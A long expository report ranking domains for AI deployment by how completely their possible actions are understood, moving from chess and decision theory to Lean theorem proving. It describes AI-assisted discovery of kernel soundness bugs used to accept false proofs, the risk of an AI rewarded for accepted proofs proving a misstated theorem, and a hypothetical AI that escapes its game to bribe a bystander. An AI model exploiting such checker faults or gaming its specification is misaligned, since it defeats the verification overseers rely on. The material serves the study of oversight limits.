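# Ranking Domains for AI Deployment by How Completely Their Possible Actions Are Understood

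## What it means to understand a domain's possible actions, and three criteria for judging it

People now use AI systems to prove theorems, lay out computer chips, design proteins, trade shares and write messages meant to persuade. These fields differ in how well people understand what a system could do in them. Written rules determine which steps a formal proof may contain, and a program can check each step against them. No such rules exist for persuasive messages, and a capable system may write one that works for reasons nobody foresaw. This affects how much an AI can safely do without supervision, because people can guard only against actions they have thought of or can rule out as a group.

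Nobody seems to have published a ranking of fields by how completely their possible actions are understood. The closest thing is one line in the notes of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and an early writer on the risks of advanced AI. It ranges from tic-tac-toe to the whole real world and leaves out nearly every field where companies deploy AI. Ranking theorem proving, chip design, biology, markets and persuasion therefore requires evidence about each field and criteria set in advance. Chess is a simple example for working out those criteria.

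### Chess on the board and chess in the room

The Laws of Chess (FIDE, 2022), published by the international chess federation, define how the pieces move in ten numbered clauses. For example, a bishop moves along diagonals, and a pawn may capture another pawn *en passant* only on the move immediately after that pawn's double step. A move is legal if and only if it meets all the requirements, so two people who disagree about a move can settle it by checking the rules. If somebody notices an illegal move during the game, the arbiter restores the position from before it and gives the opponent two extra minutes. A second illegal move by the same player normally loses the game.

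FIDE is much less confident about what happens around the board. It concedes in the preface that the Laws "cannot cover all possible situations", and it leaves arbiters to settle the gaps by analogy and fairness. Article 11, on the conduct of players, bans distracting or annoying the opponent "in any manner whatsoever", a catch-all that FIDE would not need if it could list every way of upsetting an opponent. The article gives a few examples (unreasonable claims, unreasonable draw offers, noise), sets rules on phones, and allows the arbiter to have a player's bags and clothes inspected.

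Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, a page from a now-closed site of explanatory articles that Yudkowsky helped to start, lists more ways to win a real game of chess. A player can bribe the opponent with candy or a promise of future wins, drug them, shoot them, switch pieces while they look away, pay off the referees, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. Some of these are close to events reported in chess news. ChessBase's *Player accused of poisoning opponent with mercury* (2024) describes a championship in Makhachkala, in the Russian republic of Dagestan, where a player allegedly spilled mercury near her rival's board. The Russian Chess Federation suspended her. According to a Chess.com report, *Russian chess player suspended after allegedly poisoning her rival*, the rival felt short of air, tasted iron and sat at that board for about five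 hours. The accused player reportedly confessed that she wanted her opponent out of the tournament and had meant to scare her. The Laws of Chess don't mention mercury, so only their catch-all rule covers what she allegedly did.

Yudkowsky's *Logical game* distinguishes *logical chess* from *real-world chess*. In logical chess, the universe consists only of the board and two players who stand outside it, and the rules of chess are unalterable laws of physics. Real-world chess, such as the chess played in Makhachkala, involves people who can be poisoned or bribed, which is impossible in logical chess.

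A **domain** is a field of activity in which people set an AI to work, together with everything the AI's actions there can affect. The domain of tournament chess, for example, includes the opponent's health, because a player's actions can affect it. An **option** is any action or strategy open to the agent in the domain, and the **option space** is the set of all options, including those nobody has thought of. An option space is **well understood** when people can list the possible actions and their effects, or can at least bound them with confidence. Bounding matters more in practice because the lists quickly get very long.

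### Size is a separate matter

It is tempting to treat a big option space as a mysterious one. The numbers for board games show why that is wrong.

Tic-tac-toe has nine squares, each empty or holding an X or an O, which allows 3⁹ = 19,683 patterns. Most of these, such as five Xs and no Os, can't occur in play, which leaves 5,478 positions. If rotations and reflections count as the same position, the total drops to 765. There are 255,168 possible complete games. A laptop can enumerate all of these positions and games almost instantly, and many children learn by trial and error that good play on both sides ends in a draw.

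Tromp's *John's Chess Playground* puts the number of legal chess positions at about 4.8 × 10⁴⁴, roughly 10⁴¹ times the number in tic-tac-toe. An exact count is infeasible, so he estimated it by a method that his *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44* explains. He drew 2 million candidate positions at random, and for each one he and several helpers produced either a game that reaches the position or a proof that no game can. He then multiplied the share that were legal by the total number of candidates. A short counting program on his page had earlier proved an upper bound of about 4.5 × 10⁴⁶.

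The same ten clauses cover all these positions. People will only ever reach a tiny fraction of them, but even a beginner can be certain of facts that hold in every one. For example, a bishop that starts on a dark square can never stand on a light one, however strong the player. FIDE's rules use this kind of certainty. If neither side could give checkmate by any series of legal moves, the position is "dead" and the game ends immediately as a draw. To apply that rule, an arbiter has to know something about every strategy either player could adopt from that point. This is possible on a chessboard, but nobody could write a similar rule for the room.

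A domain with few possible actions can also be poorly understood. A control panel with two unlabelled switches has only four settings, but someone who has never seen the wiring may not know what any of them does.

Knowing all the rules of a domain doesn't reveal which moves are good. People knew every legal move in chess for centuries and still misjudged many positions. Someone facing a much stronger player doesn't know that player's strategy but does know the limits on what the player can do. Knowing those limits is usually more useful than knowing the strategy when deciding what an AI may do unsupervised.

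### Rich domains

Yudkowsky calls the opposite kind of domain *rich*. He defines richness relative to human intelligence, and a rich domain must meet two conditions. Its search space must be too large and irregular for people to find all the best strategies, and people must be unable to easily use its known mechanics to place absolute bounds on what can happen there or on which goals someone could reach by strategy.

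Logical chess meets the criterion of size and irregularity but fails the other because its rules set absolute bounds. Yudkowsky therefore classes real-world chess as rich and logical chess as not. He still uses logical tic-tac-toe as his indisputable example of a narrow domain, because everything in the universe acts on everything else (a pebble thrown on Earth tugs on the Moon).

The spectrum in his notes has seven entries. It runs from the logical versions of tic-tac-toe, chess and go, through real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain and the Internet, to the real world as a whole. Real-world tic-tac-toe ranks as richer than logical go, even though tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 positions and go on a full board has around 10¹⁷⁰. The big jump comes when the players have bodies and surroundings, so the spectrum doesn't measure the size of the game.

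This material is too thin to treat as a worked-out theory. The spectrum is a bare line with no argument for its order, surrounded by the writer's reminders to himself about what to discuss. It lists nothing between real-world tic-tac-toe and the human brain, and most of the work that people hand to machines probably falls somewhere in that gap. Arbital's page is labeled "Work in progress" and includes a note to fill in a section.

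The claim in that page's title also becomes much weaker when stated precisely. The general version is that almost all real-world problems are in rich domains, or might be for all we know, because most real things are entangled with many others. Since "almost all" and "might" are vague, the page replaces this with an operational version. It considers a superintelligence whose options are any more complicated than those of a machine that only reports whether statements are provable in set theory, and says people should assign at least a one-in-three probability to being unable to mentally contain it. No calculation supports that figure, and the claim covers only superintelligences, so it gives no direct guidance about a system that is merely good at its job. It is still sensible to expect an argument from anyone who says a real-world domain is narrow, and Yudkowsky's notes recommend flagging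 every place where a safety case depends on a domain being narrow.

### Agents that people cannot contain in their minds

Richness is a property of a domain, and cognitive uncontainability is a related property of an agent working in one. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent uncontainable in a domain when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds and cannot make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but containable in the wider world, where the novice knows it won't reach out and upset the pieces.

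The usual cause is that the agent is smarter. Someone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. But Yudkowsky points out that a program less competent than a person overall can still search possibilities that people find hard to think about, and produce something nobody expected. Most anecdotes about surprising algorithms fit this description.

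*Strong* uncontainability goes further, because the agent uses facts that people don't know in strategies they would not recognise as effective even if they saw the plan. In Yudkowsky's example, an eleventh-century homeowner who wants to keep cool in summer might reasonably suggest running river water over nearby surfaces. But the homeowner would not see how an air conditioner could help, even with a perfect blueprint, because they don't know that a gas cools as it expands or that electricity can drive a compressor.

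A novice who loses to a chess program doesn't see the winning combination coming, but once it appears on the board, the novice can check that each move was legal and that the king has no escape. The novice only failed to search far enough ahead. In the air conditioner example, the observer lacks knowledge of the world, which studying the plan for longer doesn't provide. A person who reviews an AI's plans before it acts therefore has a fair chance of recognizing a strategy that is merely hard to find, provided the rules let the reviewer work out what each step does. If the AI is strongly uncontainable, the reviewer may read the whole plan, find nothing in it that looks effective, and approve it.

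A narrow enough domain removes the problem even when the agent is superior. A perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basics. Yudkowsky adds that this holds only if the player cannot act outside the game, for example by turning its own transistors into a radio, getting onto the Internet and offering a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the human in the face.

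### Reasons to expect hidden options, and reasons to rule them out

Yudkowsky lists arguments for and against worrying that a domain has hidden options of this sort. Which side is stronger depends a good deal on the domain.

One reason for worry is that some fields are poorly understood. Human psychology is the standard example. It is complicated, much of how it works is unknown, and many of the tricks people have found for exploiting it were surprising. When people keep making surprising discoveries in a field, there are probably more to find.

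The other reason is an induction from history. People in the tenth century could not have done what people did in the twentieth, even though they had the same brains, because they lacked the knowledge that accumulated in between. They presumably thought they understood the world fairly well, and people in every later century have had reason to see how much their predecessors had missed. History gives no special reason to think the present generation is the first to have the true and complete list of nature's laws.

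By contrast, people have tested some laws to great precision. No chemical reagent turns lead into gold, because a lead nucleus has 82 protons, a gold nucleus has 79, and chemical reactions rearrange only the electrons around nuclei. Even an arbitrarily intelligent chemist with a fully stocked, non-radioactive laboratory could not do it. Like the bound on the bishop, this one covers every possible strategy, but it comes from measurement instead of a rulebook.

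Yudkowsky adds a weaker argument from the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humanity sees no sign of other civilisations in so old and large a universe. The absence of visitors would be even harder to explain if undiscovered physics allowed faster-than-light travel to places nobody had visited before, so it is some evidence against such physics. This argument is hard to put to practical use, because it concerns what the most powerful possible agents could do on a cosmic scale, and deploying an AI on a trading desk doesn't depend on whether anything can travel faster than light.

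The historical induction seems weakest where the lead-and-gold argument is strongest. Tenth-century scholars had no atomic theory that had survived a thousand years of attempted counterexamples, so their being wrong about cooling houses is little evidence that modern chemists are wrong about reagents. Modern knowledge of psychology, however, may well resemble tenth-century knowledge of heat.

A well-tested law rules out a result only for an agent confined to the processes the law covers, and this limitation recurs in real domains. No chemical reaction can turn lead into gold, but a particle accelerator can do it, in uselessly small quantities, by knocking protons out of lead nuclei. Similarly, the rules of chess keep a bishop on squares of one colour, but a person can pick it up and put it on the other. A safety argument based on such a law therefore also needs some reason to believe that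 the agent has no other way to reach the result.

### Older distinctions, and what they leave out

Other people have sorted problems and environments along similar lines, for purposes of their own.

The oldest attempt of direct relevance belongs to the statistician Leonard Savage, who built the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, writes a decision as a table. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, waits beside it. The cook has three acts available: break the egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The egg has two possible states. Formally, an act is a function *f* that attaches a consequence *f(s)* to each state *s*, so that for breaking the egg into the bowl:

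*f*(good) = six-egg omelet
*f*(rotten) = no omelet, and five good eggs destroyed

If the cook isn't sure whether one bad egg ruins an omelet, Savage doubles the states from two to four to cover both answers. If the cook might respond to a ruined omelet by making toast or by taking the family to a restaurant, Savage splits the act into one for each backup plan.

Savage recognized that the method, taken to its extreme, requires a person to choose now, in full detail, a single policy for the rest of their life, which he called "utterly ridiculous". People cannot fully apply it even to planning a picnic or playing chess. He therefore confined the theory to "small worlds", problems simplified enough to plan fully before acting, and admitted that he could not give criteria for simplifying them. *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds* (Binmore, 2007) defines a world as large if some decisions in it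 cannot be worked out before they arise. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* gives two examples. A manufacturer of tin cans can correctly claim that no other design uses less tin, but the designer of an aircraft's flight control system cannot claim that a design is optimal, because the operating conditions are too complex and uncertain.

Savage and Binmore appear to disagree about chess. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, counts a game as a small world "almost by definition", while Savage put chess out of reach. They probably have different obstacles in mind. Savage means that nobody could carry out the planning, whereas Binmore seems to mean that a game comes with its states and moves already specified. This is again the difference between a domain's size and how well it is understood. Binmore's example of a large world is science, where people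 cannot even guess which states they will later think reasonable. He remarks that nobody would blame Newton for failing to consider that velocities near the speed of light do not simply add.

The table cannot show that a row is missing. Both of Savage's repairs depend on a doubt that somebody already has, as when the cook wonders about the rotten egg or thinks of toast. Neither helps with an option nobody has thought of. An eleventh-century table of ways to cool a house would have looked complete without the air conditioner.

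*Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973), which draws on city planning and design, separates the "tame" problems that science developed to handle from the "wicked" problems of social policy, which nobody can definitively describe. If people cannot settle what the problem is, they can hardly list every possible answer to it. But the paper's main concern is a separate difficulty, the lack of an agreed standard for a good outcome in a society whose members want different things. An AI might have a clear goal, such as getting a contract signed, and still face a range of options that nobody has mapped.

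"Wicked" has another meaning in psychology, which causes confusion. In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015) ask whether people learn the right lessons from experience. Feedback in a kind environment is plentiful and accurate, and in a wicked one it is poor, misleading or absent. Their opening example is an early twentieth-century New York physician known for spotting typhoid before anyone else could. He felt patients' tongues and predicted the disease, and his predictions always came true because his hands spread it from one patient to the next.

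They analyse such cases by comparing the setting in which a person learns with the setting in which the person later applies the lesson. One of their mismatches is fairly close to the problem of hidden options. A personnel manager who hires only applicants with high test scores never sees how the low scorers would have done. The manager must then make predictions about a world that contains things missing from the learning sample. A test of an AI could fail in the same way if some actions never became available during the test. Kindness concerns feedback, however, and feedback can be excellent even when the list of options is incomplete. A salesman who hears a plain yes or no after every pitch is learning in a fairly kind environment, but he has no list of all the pitches that might work. Conversely, a chess player who was never told the results would learn very little, even though the rules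 of chess are complete.

In artificial intelligence, the standard checklist comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. It classifies a task's environment by whether the agent can observe all of it, whether other agents take part, whether outcomes are certain, whether present choices affect later ones, whether things change while the agent deliberates, whether states and actions come in discrete steps, and whether the environment is known. The last property is the relevant one here, and it means that the outcomes of all actions, or at least their probabilities, are given. Alex's Notes, a reader's summary of the book, gives two examples. Solitaire is known but only partly observable, because some cards lie face down. A new computer game may be fully visible and still unknown, because the player doesn't know what the buttons do.

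Russell and Norvig treat "known" as a fact about the agent's or the designer's knowledge, not about the environment, which is the sense this report needs. But the words "all actions" cover only the actions on the designer's list. A robot arm may come with an accurate model of every movement it can make, and so count as working in a known environment, even though nobody listed "knock over the camera" as a separate action with its own consequences. The chess example also needs a qualification, since Alex's Notes give the game a finite number of states "excluding clocks".

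### Three criteria

All of these schemes start from options that somebody has already written down. Knowing where missing options come from helps in judging how likely it is that something has been left out. Off-board tricks in chess exploit gaps in the rules, use physical effects outside the game, or influence the other people present. Each of these three sources suggests a criterion. The criteria are a working tool for comparing domains, and none of the works above proposes them as a set.

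| Criterion | Question | Options easy to know | Options hard to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal rules | Do written, checkable rules settle which moves an agent may make and what each one does? | High: a program can decide whether any move is legal and compute its result | Low: general prohibitions at most, which somebody applies after the event |
| Physical closure | Can physical effects that the model omits change the outcome? | High: no omitted effect makes a difference that an agent could use | Low: results hang on materials, organisms or surroundings that the model describes only in part |
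| Human involvement | How far do results depend on people's minds and reactions? | Low: the result is the same whatever anyone believes | High: the result consists of what people come to believe or do |

A domain's possible actions are easier to know when it scores high on formal rules and physical closure, and harder to know when it scores high on human involvement.

**Formal rules** matter because they let us compute or prove whether any other action is possible, as with the dead position in chess. Only rules that define the possible moves do this, and it is easy to confuse them with rules about conduct. If a player puts a bishop on the wrong colour, the arbiter, on noticing, restores the position, and the move has no effect on the game as it continues. If a player drugs an opponent, the player may be penalised, but the opponent is still drugged. A field can therefore have thousands of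 pages of regulation and still score low on this criterion if they penalise some actions without defining which actions are possible.

**Physical closure** is complete only in a logical game, where it holds by stipulation. Every real domain has some physical interactions that a description of it omits, so requiring none would be too strict. The gravitational pull between a pebble and the Moon is real, for example, but Arbital's notes dismiss it because an AI could not isolate any controllable effect. An omitted effect matters when it is large enough to alter the result and regular enough to exploit, as when an evolved electronic circuit made use of stray radio signals. Low closure also allows strong uncontainability, because an agent that knows more physics or chemistry than its supervisors can reach its goal by a route they would not recognise.

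**Human involvement** is a separate criterion because people give an agent a way around rules that are otherwise complete. The first item on Arbital's list of chess tricks is a legal move chosen because this opponent is likely to misread it. The rules determine how that move affects the pieces (Article 3) but not how it affects the opponent. People also notice what others are doing to them and change their behaviour, so last year's list of what worked may now be wrong. An agent can affect people physically as well as psychologically, which is one reason the criteria overlap. Mercury beside a chessboard has physical effects that the rules do not model, and the player who allegedly put it there is said to have wanted to frighten someone.

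Logical chess gets the best possible score on all three criteria. Tournament chess has the same excellent rules for the board but does badly on the rest, and that weakness makes almost everything on Arbital's list possible. We can't tell from chess alone whether strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. The table leaves out the number of possible moves, for the reasons explained earlier with tic-tac-toe and chess.

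### The same domain for a weaker and a stronger agent

A score is always relative to a particular agent. Yudkowsky's definitions include this through phrases such as "relative to us", and the relativity applies in two directions.

How completely a domain's possible actions are understood depends on who is observing it. Tic-tac-toe holds no surprises for an adult who knows how to force a draw, but it holds many for a four-year-old. Chemistry became better understood when people learned what atoms consist of, although the chemicals behaved exactly as before.

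The set of possible actions depends just as much on who is acting. A chess program that can only output moves in standard notation has, for practical purposes, no options beyond the board. It can't bribe anyone, although a person in the tournament hall could. A more general system given the same job, an email account and a budget would also have the options available to people in the hall, even though the rules of chess and the layout of the hall are the same. More knowledge expands a system's options in the same way as more equipment. A stronger system might deliberately seek out and use an electrical effect that a weaker one could only find by accident.

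A domain can be effectively closed for one generation of systems and open for the next. A long, clean record with the weaker system provides evidence about the options that system could reach, but much less about those it couldn't. Anyone who replaces the system with a better one therefore has to score the domain again.

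## Theorem proving: complete rules and an imperfect checker

Of the five fields, formal proof is the closest to logical chess. In 2026, AI systems became strong enough to prove famous theorems and to find mistakes in the programs that check proofs, so events that year show how a well-understood domain holds up when a much stronger agent arrives.

### From a statement to an accepted proof

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics in a language exact enough for a computer to check. The one behind most of the results below is Lean. Leonardo de Moura developed its first version in 2013 as a Microsoft project for proving code correct, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Here is a complete Lean proof that if *p* and *q* both hold, then *q* and *p* both hold:

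```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  exact ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line gives the formal statement. The sign ∧ means "and", the arrow means "implies", and *p* and *q* stand for any two statements. The other two lines are instructions for building a proof. The first instruction assumes that *p* ∧ *q* holds and names this assumption *h*. The second gives a pair made of the right half of *h* followed by the left half. A person or an AI can write these lines.

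Lean then translates the instructions into a *proof term*, a single expression that is the whole proof:

```
fun p q h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

Lean can do this because it treats every statement as a type (a kind of data, as in programming) and every proof as an item of that type. A proof of *p* ∧ *q* is a pair that holds a proof of *p* and a proof of *q*. A proof that *p* implies *q* is a function that turns any proof of *p* into a proof of *q*. To check a proof, a computer only has to check that the types match.

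The kernel, the small program that accepts or rejects finished proofs, does this for the term above. Since *h* has type *p* ∧ *q*, its right half has type *q* and its left half has type *p*. The pair therefore has type *q* ∧ *p*, as the statement requires, and the kernel accepts it. If the two halves were in their original order, the pair would have type *p* ∧ *q*, and the kernel would reject it. The check does not depend on what *p* and *q* mean.

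Finally, Lean can export the term to a file so that an independent checker can verify it again. The main one is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. A tool called Comparator also confirms that the theorem proved is the one requested.

The kernel has to be correct, but the software that translates the instructions into a term does not. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), de Moura describes that software as untrusted by design, because an attacker could bypass it anyway. If the software produces a bad term, the kernel should reject it. In principle, this lets mathematicians accept a proof from an author they don't trust, including an AI.

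### Proofs that nobody can follow

AI systems now write proofs of the same form as the example, but millions of lines longer. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines. When Anthropic asked the writer of the blog Xena Project to look at it, the writer's own computer ran out of memory, and compiling the proof took a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory (Xena Project, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest arguments in mathematics. In September, OpenAI wrote its solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in Lean.

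On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the non-trivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line. This would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. The release consisted of a four-page note and an archive of Lean code, with no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers counted 175,187 files and around 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and that the code had no comments.

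The volunteers confirmed that the archive compiled, that its copy of Mathlib (Lean's community library of mathematics) matched the official one byte for byte, and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's own checker and four other kernels accepted every module. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof.

Alpöge says he has not mastered large parts of the argument, and at the time nobody could explain it from end to end. He credits Claude with the decisive idea, which was to use a growing chain of constructions called theta lifts to imitate an older method for curves over finite fields. A prose version was more than 250,000 pages long, and he chose not to publish it.

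The agent found a strategy that no human had thought of, and people accepted the result within two days. They could do so because a correct kernel accepts a proof only if the theorem follows from the axioms, whatever strategy the proof uses. A reviewer of a business plan or a drug candidate has no comparable way to approve it without understanding it.

### How the domain scores

On formal rules, theorem proving scores as high as a real activity can. Mathematicians also know a good deal about the limits of what can be proved in Lean. Earlier work showed that Lean's logic is free of contradiction exactly when an extension of standard set theory is. The extension adds infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", which are extremely large infinite sets. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) proves a closer match: a formula in the language of second-order arithmetic, which covers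 whole numbers and sets of them, has a proof in Lean if and only if it has one in that set theory. Even an arbitrarily clever AI could not get such a formula past a correct kernel unless it was also provable in that set theory.

We can't tell from this which open problems have proofs, just as we can't tell from the rules of chess which moves win. It also still rests on one assumption, that the set theory contains no contradiction.

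Physical closure is high but incomplete, because a kernel is a program running on a machine. Human involvement is almost nil in the verdict itself, because persuasion can't change a type-checker's output. People do choose the formal statement before the check, and they read the proof or act on the result afterward. These scores put theorem proving first among the five fields. The remaining gaps are faults in the kernel or the software around it, and formal statements that don't match what their authors meant.

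### Faults in the kernel

A kernel is *sound* if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. If it accepts even one, someone can use that falsehood to "prove" any theorem, because anything follows from a contradiction.

Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, the organisation that maintains Lean, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that for many years people found very few soundness bugs in Lean, until AI models became very good at finding them in 2026.

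In March 2026, before the run of faults began, de Moura argued for independent checkers. A stored proof term is a certificate, so anyone can write a program to check it without trusting Lean's own software. A Lean talk (2026) in June listed several such programs and argued that a disagreement between two kernels about a proof would expose a bug that neither would catch alone. The argument is plausible, but this method exposes a bug only if the two kernels disagree.

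On 22 July, Lean fixed a fairly mild fault that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to Lean's release notes (2026), only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it, and such a program already had more direct ways to cheat. The fault did not affect Comparator, the recommended way to check proofs from untrustworthy sources.

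The next fault was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Nobody has found a counterexample, but both Lean and a week-old version of nanoda accepted the disproof.

Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of a falsehood and reported it, and the Lean team had a fix within an hour. De Moura's postmortem traces the failure to two unrelated mistakes. The official kernel left one part of a complicated kind of type definition unchecked. Nanoda checked that part but failed to verify a name elsewhere. Kumar's proof contained an expression that the official kernel never inspected, written in a form that the old version of nanoda accepted. Nanoda's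 mistake had been publicly known and fixed for about a week. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report.

De Moura concluded that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users must keep both checkers up to date. Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, was less impressed. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. He compared storing proofs to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first one breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either.

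The August record gives some support to both. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with the company's internal AI models and found further mistakes. According to the postmortem, Nanoda would have caught all of the first batch. Lean's notes of 10 August (2026) list twelve changes to the kernel, two of which fixed soundness faults that affected Comparator when used without an external checker. Selsam then found three more ways to prove a falsehood, which Lean's notes of 21 August (2026) describe.

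| Date of fix | Kind of fault | Did independent checking stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Kernel allowed undefined variables in one kind of declaration | Yes, through the recommended route |
| 28 July | Kernel left part of a type definition unchecked | No, with a week-old nanoda |
| 21 August | Kernel's answers depended on the order of earlier questions | Yes, nanoda rejected both false proofs |
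| 21 August | Kernel mistook what sort of object a term was | No, nanoda accepted the false proof too |
| 21 August | Memory corruption in the software that runs the kernel | Yes, for checkers that don't use that software |

Paulson's remark was out of date within weeks, although nobody needed nanoda to learn about these faults. In the fourth row, one false proof got past up-to-date versions of two programs that different people had written in different languages. This is worse for the March argument than the Collatz case was.

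Independent checkers protect much better against accidents than against a deliberate search for faults. Suppose that each of two checkers wrongly accepts one honest but mistaken proof in a thousand, and that their faults are unrelated. Both will then accept only one such proof in a million. But an attacker can search for one fault in each checker and a proof that uses both, so a second checker may only double the work. A third and a fourth still help, particularly if their designs differ. Lean4lean, a checker by Mario Carneiro, for example, had the Collatz fault because it ported its handling of those type definitions from the official checker.

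The distinction also explains why the faults went unnoticed for so long. According to Lean's notes of 14 September 2026, all three August faults require a deliberately constructed input, so they don't threaten someone who is only checking their own ordinary work. For years almost everyone who used Lean was trying to write a correct proof. The kernel was effectively closed for those users, and it opened when systems arrived that could search it for faults. Breitner writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean without being asked, which is reassuring about motive so far, but events that summer had already shown that the ability exists.

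### Checkers that come with proofs

The lasting remedy is to prove the checker itself correct. Carneiro has worked on this for years, and *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2026) reports that a partial verification had already exposed one soundness bug. The part covering the type definitions in the Collatz case was still unfinished in July. De Moura thinks completing it would have revealed the fault.

Breitner took a faster route, closely supervising Claude as it wrote a new kernel, *con-leche*, and a proof of its consistency. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that consistency here means every collection of definitions and theorems con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. There are mathematical objects of which all the accepted statements are true, so con-leche can't accept a false statement. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds and executes 31% fewer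 instructions than the official kernel, so the extra assurance doesn't slow it down.

The guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent. It also depends on the official Lean kernel, which checked the proof, even though con-leche is supposed to catch that kernel's mistakes. Bugs in con-leche's compiler or in the software it runs on could also make its results wrong. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust as a second kernel, *con-ron*, and to prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. The two kernels share a design but use different compilers, so a fault in one compiler should make their results differ.

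Both kernels accepted the Riemann proof in November. The extra kernels were particularly useful for the parts of its code that skipped Lean's usual front-end checks and left the kernel as the only safeguard. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* describes how specialists still disagree about whether Lean's ways of failing are finite and open to human understanding, or whether stronger AI will find some that get past expert review.

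### Faults in the software around the kernel

The last row of the table records a fault outside the kernel's logic. Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory while Lean runs, counts how many times each object is in use. If the count grew too large for its allotted space, memory became corrupted, and an attacker could use the corruption to produce a false proof. This worked only on machines with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, so the result of checking a proof could depend on the computer's available memory, a small but real failure of physical closure. The arithmetic library that Lean used for very large numbers also had bugs that could produce wrong results in rare cases, and Lean now requires a newer version.

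Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another fault of this kind. While trying out an AI code-review tool, the security company found a text-handling function whose logical definition in Lean and compiled machine code gave different answers in an extreme case. Each answer is harmless on its own, but a proof that relies on both contains a contradiction, from which the company derived Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The Lean team merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and fixed the disagreement itself five days later.

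The kernel had worked correctly. The proof used a feature that lets a user accept the compiler's result instead of having the kernel compute it. Lean records this as an extra axiom, which anyone who listed the theorem's axioms would have seen. This is why the volunteers checked the Riemann proof for extra axioms before trying anything more elaborate.

Checking a proof can also be dangerous because Lean is a programming language, and compiling a proof can run code written by whoever submitted it. The Xena Project writer put Anthropic's 13 million lines in a sandbox, an isolated area of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete every file on the machine. An AI allowed to submit Lean source code therefore has many more options than one that can submit only a finished proof term.

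### A correct proof of the wrong statement

A perfect kernel would still not know what anybody meant to prove. Xena Project gives the following example, which looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The statement is that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* is at least 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ is different from *c*ⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the statement is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, and only an attempt to prove it would fail.

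This slip is fairly safe because it makes the theorem unprovable, and somebody will wonder why. A slip that makes the theorem easier is worse. If the theorem required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, it would be vacuously true because no such *n* exists, and the kernel would correctly accept a one-line proof.

A Lean expert can read a short statement and spot such mistakes, but some statements are very long because Mathlib doesn't yet contain the concepts they need. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a major open problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of new code. Axiom's theorem on finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions inside an AI-written library, and Xena Project had met nobody who claimed to have checked its definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. The best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is that Axiom proved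 it, since a classification with a wrongly defined group would probably be false and so have no proof. This evidence is decent, but much weaker than the kernel's check of the proof steps. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easier to check because Mathlib already contained a definition that people could read.

Sometimes the Lean code doesn't attempt the main theorem. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, of which 290 came with Lean code that Xena Project considered. In about 38 of those, the code neither states nor proves the paper's main result. For example, one paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI described the files only as code that goes with the papers, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside the name of a famous conjecture could easily think the proof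 of the conjecture had been checked.

Misstating a theorem is the closest equivalent in theorem proving to cheating at a board game by switching the pieces. An AI rewarded for every accepted proof could succeed by proving a different statement from the one intended, and no rule of inference forbids that. Comparator prevents the simplest version of this by requiring the proof to match a statement that somebody fixed beforehand. It can't check whether that statement was the right one, so a person still has to read it.

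### An AI that answers only yes

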